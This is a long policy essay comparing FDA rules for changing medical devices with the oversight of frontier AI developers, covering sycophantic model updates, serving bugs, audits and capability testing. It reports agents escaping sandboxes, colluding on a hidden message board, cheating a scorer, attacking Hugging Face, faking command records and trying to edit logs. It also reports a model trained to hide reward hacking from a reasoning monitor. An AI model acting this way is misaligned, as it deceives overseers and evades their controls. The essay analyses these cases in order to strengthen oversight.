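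Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority for the Pre-Cert scheme. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), he said the agency had wanted good manufacturing practice for digital health "on steroids". Al-Faruque also notes that appraisals favour established companies because start-ups have little record to show. Thompson preferred a narrower approach in which the FDA approves a protocol for how a particular product may change.

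### Supplements to an approved device

The FDA has long let makers change even the devices it reviews most closely without repeating the whole review. After a device receives premarket approval (PMA), its maker files a *supplement* before making most changes that affect safety or effectiveness. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* explains what each type of supplement requires. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) reports 10,776 supplements for 373 devices approved from 2008 to 2019.

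| Type of supplement | Typical change | What the FDA requires | Share of supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | A new use, or a significant change in design or performance | Substantial clinical data and a full review | 1.2% |
| 180-day | A significant change to materials, components or software | In most cases, new laboratory or animal tests only | 16.7% |
| Real-time | A minor change to design, software or labelling | A joint review by the FDA and the maker, at a meeting or similar | 11.5% |
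| Special | A labelling or manufacturing change that makes the device safer | Confirmation that the change qualifies, after which the maker can go ahead | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice or 135-day supplement | A new manufacturing method | Notice, after which the maker can go ahead in 30 days unless the FDA objects | 67.3% |

A new generation of the device may need a new PMA. At the other extreme, a maker that rewords an internal procedure for clarity can note the change in its own files.

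Outside the panel-track route, the FDA generally assumes that the original clinical trial still applies to the changed device, so the maker has to test only what it altered. That assumption is usually reasonable for a new way of welding a case but riskier for a redesigned part. Yet only 18 of the 1,635 supplements that changed a device's design or components went through the panel-track route, while 61 percent went through the real-time route, which is for minor changes.

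Two of the best-known failures involved leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St Jude Medical's Riata reached patients through supplements to device approvals from the mid-1990s. Doctors implanted them in hundreds of thousands of people worldwide. The leads failed at high rates, and researchers linked them to multiple deaths. Medtronic recalled its lead in 2007, and St Jude recalled Riata in 2011.

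More generally, Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall (6% to 64%). These figures compare devices with more and fewer supplements per year (the median was 2.5), not changed devices with unchanged ones. The researchers' model included the square root of the cumulative number of supplements, because the raw number violated one of the model's assumptions, so compounding the 28% for a device with ten extra supplements would be a mistake.

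The study can't show that the changes caused the recalls. A widely used device gives its maker more reasons to improve it and more chances to discover a fault. A maker may also file a supplement to fix the very problem that leads to a recall. Even when the timing suggests a link, the records rarely show whether a change caused a recall. In 2010 the FDA approved a change to a part called a bend relief on the HeartMate II heart pump, and in 2012 the pump had a Class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. The FDA's database does not record whether the change was responsible.

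After adjustment, panel-track supplements were not associated with extra recalls, although they cover some of the riskiest changes. Dubin and colleagues think the clinical data may have had some protective effect, but 132 supplements are too few to show much either way.

### Approving future changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the FDA ended the precertification pilot, Congress wrote into law the kind of protocol that Thompson favoured, called a *predetermined change control plan*. A maker can describe future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make them without applying again.

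The current guidance for AI-enabled devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It covers 510(k), De Novo and PMA devices. A plan must list the planned changes, describe how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers which changes still need a new application. An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the three parts of a plan in detail.

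The maker of software that looks for signs of disease in chest scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new patients and to accept images from a newer scanner. For each change, the maker must specify in advance which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what score counts as a pass and how it will inform users. The maker must not test the software on images used in training, and the test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. The FDA recommends keeping the list of planned changes short and specific. The software must also keep its intended use, so the maker can't use the plan to turn software for lung disease into software for heart disease.

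If the retrained version passes, the maker can release it and keep the evidence in its own records. If it fails, the plan no longer covers that release. To release it anyway, or to make a significant change that isn't on the list, the maker will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded.

The plan relies on both kinds of check. Product reviewers approve the test and the pass mark, but they trust the company to run the test honestly. The FDA must therefore refuse a plan in a PMA if the company's manufacturing controls don't meet the rules. Precertification would have required broader trust, because the company's general record would have replaced some of the evidence about each product.

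To guard against predicate creep, a rival that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

One maker has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to reach the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

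Even with a fixed pass mark, a maker can test into compliance by retraining a model until a version passes, much as a drug maker might retest tablets. If a poor version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that tests 20 such versions has about a 64% chance of at least one pass, assuming independent results. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, as the FDA advises for drug retests, or require fresh test data.

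These plans also do little about a device that gets worse without any change by its maker, such as when hospitals buy new scanners. *AEGIS* reports that more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices had been authorised by June 2026 and that most remain locked after authorisation. Gradual decline doesn't count as a reportable event, so it won't show up in the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar approach. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification to a medical AI system triggers a new assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. The act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a vague one could allow almost anything. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* addresses the same concern in the US, warning that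 an FDA plan is not blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

### Which evidence survives a change to a frontier model

An AI system that reads medical scans performs one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test image. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that most AI devices authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems like this and that none used generative AI. Nobody can set a comparable pass mark for everything a frontier model might do. But the question behind a PMA supplement, whether evidence from before a change describes the product after it, still applies to these models.

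Whether a trusted developer can release or change a product without full review depends on what the developer tested. A test result applies to a particular combination of weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, thinking time (how much computation the model can use to reason before it answers) and safeguards.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still holds | What needs new tests |
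|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | Evidence about the developer's general practices | Everything about the model |
| Further training of the same weights | Earlier results as a baseline, but no assurance that they still hold | Behaviour, plus any dangerous capability the training could have raised |
| Changed system prompt | Capability tests that drew out the model's best performance under any prompt | Behaviour under the new prompt, including what the model refuses |
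| New tools | Tests of what the model can do without them | Capabilities and behaviour with the tools connected |
| Longer thinking time | Capability tests at the new limit or above it | Capabilities and behaviour at the new limit, if earlier tests allowed less time |
| Removed safeguards | Tests of the model's capabilities without safeguards | Whether the remaining protections are enough |

After a product changes, earlier evidence of danger is usually more reliable than earlier evidence of safety. A model that could already plan a serious cyberattack without internet access can probably still do so with it, but a failure without access is weak evidence that the model would also fail with it. When a developer instead takes away tools or shortens the thinking time, an earlier finding that the model lacked a dangerous capability generally still holds.

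A developer can avoid repeating tests for dangerous capabilities by running them with the longest thinking time and the widest set of tools it expects to offer, and with the safeguards switched off. Later changes within those limits then need no new capability tests, much as a sealing machine can run at any temperature within its validated range. Behaviour is harder to cover this way, because a model that behaves well with every tool connected may behave differently under another system prompt. New weights fall outside the tested range, because no setting of the old model limits what a new one can do.

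Removing a safeguard can invalidate the reason for allowing a model's release, even though the model's capabilities stay the same. Suppose a regulator accepted a model that could help with biological weapons because a filter blocked such requests. If the developer drops the filter, that reason no longer holds, although the capability results are still valid. Publishing the weights has the same effect, because users can then run the model without the filter.

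Further training is the hardest change to classify. A small round may only teach the model a new answer format, or it may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-4o further. GPT-4o was a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May. It expected this update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

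OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what changed. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on a set of *reward signals*, such as whether they are correct or safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

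Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the new version.

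OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday there was clearly a problem. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could pose risks to mental health. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

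OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test checked whether the update followed them. The user trial was a poor substitute because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to flatter people for good ratings would probably do well in such a trial. As with the old heparin tests, a larger sample would not have revealed the fault.

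In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

An FDA-style change plan would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to test for sycophancy. An outside reviewer who saw only the scores would probably have approved the update too, though one who also saw the testers' doubts might have given them more weight, having no stake in the launch. Requiring full approval for every update would have delayed the repair. The Sunday change to the system prompt was itself an untested update to a product with hundreds of millions of users, but waiting would have left them with the faulty model. The FDA's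 special supplements are a sensible precedent because they let a maker put certain safety improvements into effect before the agency finishes its review.

For planned updates, a regulator could require the developer to name its reward signals and to include release tests that don't depend on them. In this case, testers could have given the old and new versions the same bad business plan and compared how often each praised it.

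## Using process controls on frontier AI developers

Everyone who used OpenAI's flattering update encountered the same fault, because every server ran a copy of the same weights. Tablets from a drug plant, by contrast, can vary, and GMP exists to make each one match the formula the FDA has already approved. Developers can check that two copies of a model's weights match far more reliably than any test can show that two tablets do. They compute a *hash* of each copy, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does.

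Training is the stage that looks most like production, but each training run creates a new design. Even if a developer repeats a recipe, the run usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so it produces a somewhat different model. A drug maker can validate a process on repeated batches, but the largest training runs are so expensive that a frontier developer rarely repeats one, and it changes the recipe for the next model. The developer can try a recipe on small models first, but moving to full scale may reveal new problems, as Judge Wolin said of drug batches.

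Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computation. Nobody has shown that training settings similarly predict whether the model will help someone build a weapon or deceive its users, so a developer's training records can't replace tests of the model for those hazards. An inspector who treated training as a production line would check only that the developer had followed its recipe. Elixir Sulfanilamide would have passed that check, because its makers followed their recipe, but the recipe itself was poisonous.

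### When identical weights give different answers

Variation returns when a developer runs a model for customers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, explains how this happened to the company's Claude models. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each kind of chip needs its own software adjustments, and the company aims for equivalent answers from all three.

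In August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's models worse. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes company notices showing that Sonnet 4 had problems for almost a month and two larger models had them for 56.5 hours.

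InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that complaints about Claude's performance looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic's quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A random sample of 373 requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 0.8% that went to the wrong server. But if testers could recognise only one bad answer in ten, they would have needed about 3,700 requests for the same chance of finding one. A log of which server handled each request would have shown every misdirected one without anyone having to judge an answer.

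Approval before release couldn't have prevented these faults, because they arose after release and didn't change the weights. The same kind of mistake could disable a safety filter on one type of chip but not the others. An assessor should therefore ask for test results from every platform that serves the model, and for checks that the developer runs on the live service.

### Six hazards and the records that reveal them

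Serving faults and several hazards with worse consequences come from how a developer runs its operations. An assessor can look for each in records that a careful developer should already keep.

| Hazard | Record to ask for | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Logs of who opened or copied the weights, and reports from people hired to try to steal them | A copy or a large outgoing transfer that nobody can explain |
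| Training errors | A dated list of every reward signal and its changes, with samples of the text each one scored | A penalty that scored text the written plan excluded |
| Leaked test material | Searches of the training data for test questions, and a list of who could see the answers | A match, or a model that produces an answer without doing the work |
| Weak containment of research models | Results of attempts to break out of the test environment, with alert and stop times | An open route to the internet, or an alert that nobody acted on |
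| Skipped tests | Dated original results, compared with the release date and the developer's own policy | A missing result, or one dated after release |
| Unreported incidents | The complete alert log, compared with the incident reports | A serious alert with no investigation, or an investigation with no report |

Testing a model cannot reveal that someone has stolen it, because the stolen copy behaves just like the original. The thief can run the copy without the developer's filters, and nobody can recall it. Theft is also the hazard with the clearest outside standard. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, looked for stated conditions under which a developer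 may resume work after a pause. It found phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level", with RAND's scale as the one real exception. For most other hazards, an assessor can hold a developer only to its own rules.

If the answers to a test of dangerous capabilities get into a model's training data, the model may look more dangerous than it is, while a leaked test of good behaviour may make it look safer. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether the test leaked.

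An assessor can recognise a skipped test only if they know what the developer promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' promises, including when and how often they will test and what would make them halt a release or stop development. An assessor could also use OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for models covered by the EU's AI Act.

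Published reports are a poor substitute for dated test results. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that in 2025 Google released the model weeks before publishing a safety report, which one governance expert called "meager". The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, but the original, dated result files could quickly show whether it did.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

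In October 2026 Google disclosed the kind of training error that these records can expose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers search that text for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results. If the model mentions this plan in its reasoning, a monitor can catch it. But if training penalises the mention, the model can score better by either giving up the shortcut or leaving it out of the reasoning. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its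 reasoning.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

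Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, with 888 mentioned and 112 unmentioned. If the signs of hacking change in proportion to the actual number of shortcuts, it would take 1,260 by the end, with about 801 mentioned and 459 unmentioned. The unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%, far less than 61%. The figures probably differ because the 61% counts words, and the model used fewer words for each shortcut.

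A monitor that searched for those words would have found 61% fewer of them in a model that was apparently cheating more. Reading more of the reasoning would not have helped. A reviewer who saw only the before-and-after scores would have had good reason to think the training had worked.

The training record shows why those scores can't be trusted. An assessor only has to check what text the penalty scored, which doesn't require interpreting the model. The written plan would not be enough, because the penalty was misplaced by accident and the plan presumably put it in the right place. The assessor has to open a sample of scored items and check whether they contain the reasoning, much as an FDA investigator compares a machine's actual temperature readings with the validated range.

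For comparison, Google had a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change in the other run, although this is only one pair of small runs.

An assessor can't tell from the record how often a model cheats. An assessor who finds such an error should discount tests that rely on reading the model's reasoning and ask for tests of the work itself, such as running the sorting program on inputs the model has never seen. The assessor would need other evidence to determine whether a model that hides its shortcuts is also misaligned in more serious ways.

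### The break-in at Hugging Face

Weak containment caused the best-documented failure so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task required an *agent*, a model that uses software tools over many steps, to exploit a flaw in a program and obtain a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full ability. OpenAI relied instead on *sandboxes*, closed computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

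The sandboxes failed, and agents compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

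Nobody had told the agents to target the platform. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the hidden strings, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. In their reasoning, the agents most often said they were joining the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

A regulator that examined models only before release would have missed all of this. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's publications. To cover hazards like this one, rules have to apply while a developer is still training and testing a model.

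According to the Japanese report, the internal software service the agents were using to exchange messages became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI opened a security response the next day. Greenblatt dates the first message on a new board, on the same kind of service, to July 8. As an FDA investigator would when reviewing a corrective action file, an assessor should ask what OpenAI changed after July 4 and whether anyone checked that the change had worked before the tests continued.

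In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the investigators had, an agent had deliberately made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. The examples were simple trials and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit the original logs, but the investigators saw no case in which they succeeded. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Because the product under test falsified these records, rather than employees as at Ranbaxy, a developer needs to keep its original logs where no model can alter them, and an assessor needs to compare those logs with the transcripts.

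### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

OpenAI described its first response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. Its earlier monitoring had focused on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, so it did not cover some other training and testing with tools. The company now required monitoring whenever models at or above a certain capability level used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

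OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false when the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

A real alarm came on September 20, when a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the stop mechanism had failed. An assessor who read only the August policy would have found a sensible rule, and would have needed to compare it with the September log to see that detection worked but stopping didn't. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

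OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the resulting system, which has four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with a human response. How much each one matters depends on the stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
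| Research | A closed environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, company messages and source code | Tests of behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many users, tasks and settings, including hostile users | Tests of behaviour, filters and later investigation of suspicious use |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's training alone to prevent harm. Several barriers surround each job, so that one fault should not open a route to the internet. The company also has its strongest models continually attack those barriers to find gaps before a model in training does. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company concedes that even several layers can't guarantee containment. A safety review must assess both the model and its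 safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

To stop models faster, the company built the system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that generates the output, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

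The 35 seconds begin only with the order to stop the job. 日本時事新聞 reports that the job now stops automatically once the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, long enough for a fast-moving agent to do a lot. An assessor should ask for unannounced drills that measure the time from the breach to the last word of output. After an earlier escape by a model built for long tasks, OpenAI replayed past incidents to check that its new safeguards caught them. This is like checking whether complaints stop after a pump maker replaces a faulty connector. However, a replay tests only for faults that have already happened.

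OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, not only before releasing a model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For now, an assessor should expect a good account of the controls and a weaker argument that they are sufficient.

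### How much assurance an outside audit gives

Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use, because a company can cause harm with a model it never sells.

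The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier developers generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. The top two levels are not feasible yet. At AAL-3 auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

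The scale is useful because each audit comes with a stated degree of doubt. A buyer who reads that a developer "passed an audit" might assume that the auditors looked for fraud, as many people probably assumed about the certified maker of PIP breast implants. The buyer would learn from an AAL-1 report that the auditors mostly couldn't look for it.

Each finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. They would return early after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks would monitor the live service for changes. Such checks might have shortened the month-long period when Claude's answers were worse.

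### Auditors who see what the company shows them

One objection is that a company will pay for the audit and choose what the auditors see. Both happened at PIP, and an AI developer has even more to choose from, since it may have thousands of runs and could show auditors only the tidy ones.

The Hugging Face investigation is a partial test because METR and Redwood took no payment for it, but they still saw only part of what happened. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs. Virtually all their data came from one week, although agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after July 13. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for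 a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Commenters on the report's LessWrong page pointed to further limits. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact the report, and METR and Redwood will need OpenAI's goodwill to get access next time. One commenter said the report was not independent "in any sense".

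The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did that week. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning and twice invited them back when the data proved inadequate. The report says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to the report's conclusions. Those conclusions included mass cheating and falsified records, which no company would want to publicize. However, the investigation provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI's controls are now adequate.

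The auditors also depended on the company's technology. OpenAI paid for around $400,000 of AI processing, which the auditors used because there were too many transcripts to read by hand in the time available. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the break-in. In one case, its output described an agent's malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. Future auditors should check a random sample by hand and repeat the analysis with a model from another developer.

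How auditors are paid still matters. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, economists assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had someone repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the plants cut their pollution. Brundage and colleagues urge similar experiments with payment, along with disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body to oversee the auditors. Rotating auditors would guard against the familiarity that may have weakened the FDA's repeat inspections.

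None of these controls gives an auditor the right to see records the company wants to withhold. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious. As long as developers can refuse, the worst incidents may get the least scrutiny. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, says California's frontier AI law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen the people and institutions that would do the checking.

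An auditor with a legal right of access should start with the complete index of training runs, tests and alerts, and choose which ones to examine. At OpenAI, an auditor who could choose the dates would probably have started in May.

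## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before approval

Even an auditor with complete training records would still need to test the model, because data and computing power predict its abilities only roughly.

One example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI (2024) trained with the same reinforcement learning process as its larger model o1, but with pretraining focused on science and mathematics. It cost 80% less to use than o1-preview, an early version of o1, but did better in mathematics and programming.

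| Test | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, a high-school mathematics competition | 70.0% | 44.6% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1650 | 1258 |
| Advanced science questions | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| High-school hacking challenges, 12 tries each | 28.7% | 43.0% |

A regulator who tested only the larger model would have missed that the smaller one was better at mathematics. Using programming skill to judge hacking ability would also have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

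### Forecasting abilities before training ends

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from about 7,000 models to estimate the best result developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining computation. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against later models. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve, presumably because developers had found better ways to train them.

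The researchers checked this only at levels of computation that both the older and the newer models had used. A frontier model often uses more computation than any earlier model, so its developer needs forecasts from the part of the curve that nobody has checked. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which only a minority of such forecasting rules were reliable beyond the data used to create them.

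A model's success on long tasks is especially hard to forecast. Suppose a cyberattack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right on the first try. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete 3% of attacks, while one that succeeds at 95% will complete 19%, and one that succeeds at 98% will complete 52%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete whole attacks.

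Forecasts could in time replace some tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports accurate predictions of benchmark scores from the training budget alone, based on 130 experiments with models much smaller than today's largest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by an average of two percentage points, and it also worked on model families it had not seen. A developer can also make a forecast before the model exists and, if it predicts dangerous capabilities, strengthen its sandboxes in advance.

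The most useful forecast for a regulator would be of *uplift*, the extra success that people have at a harmful task because they can use the model. Measuring uplift takes trials with human participants, which can last months, while new models appear every few weeks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting it from cheap benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the change in uplift, each B is the change in one benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier human trials. For a minor new version, the developer would usually run only the benchmarks, adding human trials as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a set threshold.

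This would be like trusting a steriliser's temperature record, except that most of the measurements behind the β values haven't been made yet. Each one requires a human trial, and researchers have run few such trials.

Forecasts have also underestimated how fast dangerous capabilities would grow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then changed the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The next two models AISI reported on substantially exceeded both trends.

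A regulator could reasonably accept a forecast instead of a test when the developer has used a familiar training method and the predicted result is far below the threshold. If the predicted result is close to the threshold, someone has to test the model.

### Steps in a capability assessment

A capability assessment tests whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, or help a person do it, under conditions that favour success. The table lists the steps in order.

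| Step | Main choice | Sign of a weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harmful task | A whole attack, or one skill within it | Quiz questions stand in for practical work |
| Set a threshold | Any success, a success rate, or a gain over people without the model | The tester chose it after seeing the results |
| Obtain access | The strongest version with safeguards off, or the product users will get | Refusals count as inability |
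| Elicit | Which tools, instructions, number of tries and computing budget to allow | Scores were still rising when the budget ran out |
| Compare with people | Experts, or novices without the model | Nobody measured how people do on the same task |
| Report uncertainty | Which intervals, failed runs and differences from real use to publish | A percentage without the number of runs |

The threshold determines which tests count. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test on a poorly defended network can't show whether a model meets that definition. A threshold should also have a consequence. When Astra neared this one, OpenAI paused whatever internal work with the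 model did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Testers need the safeguards off because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has a dangerous capability. Someone who stole the model or got around its refusals could use any such capability.

*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance during a test. One of the simplest methods is to let the model work longer, which testers measure in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker can do the same by buying more tokens, which takes no skill. In one simulated attack run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. AISI compared seven models in this way and saw no point at which extra tokens stopped helping.

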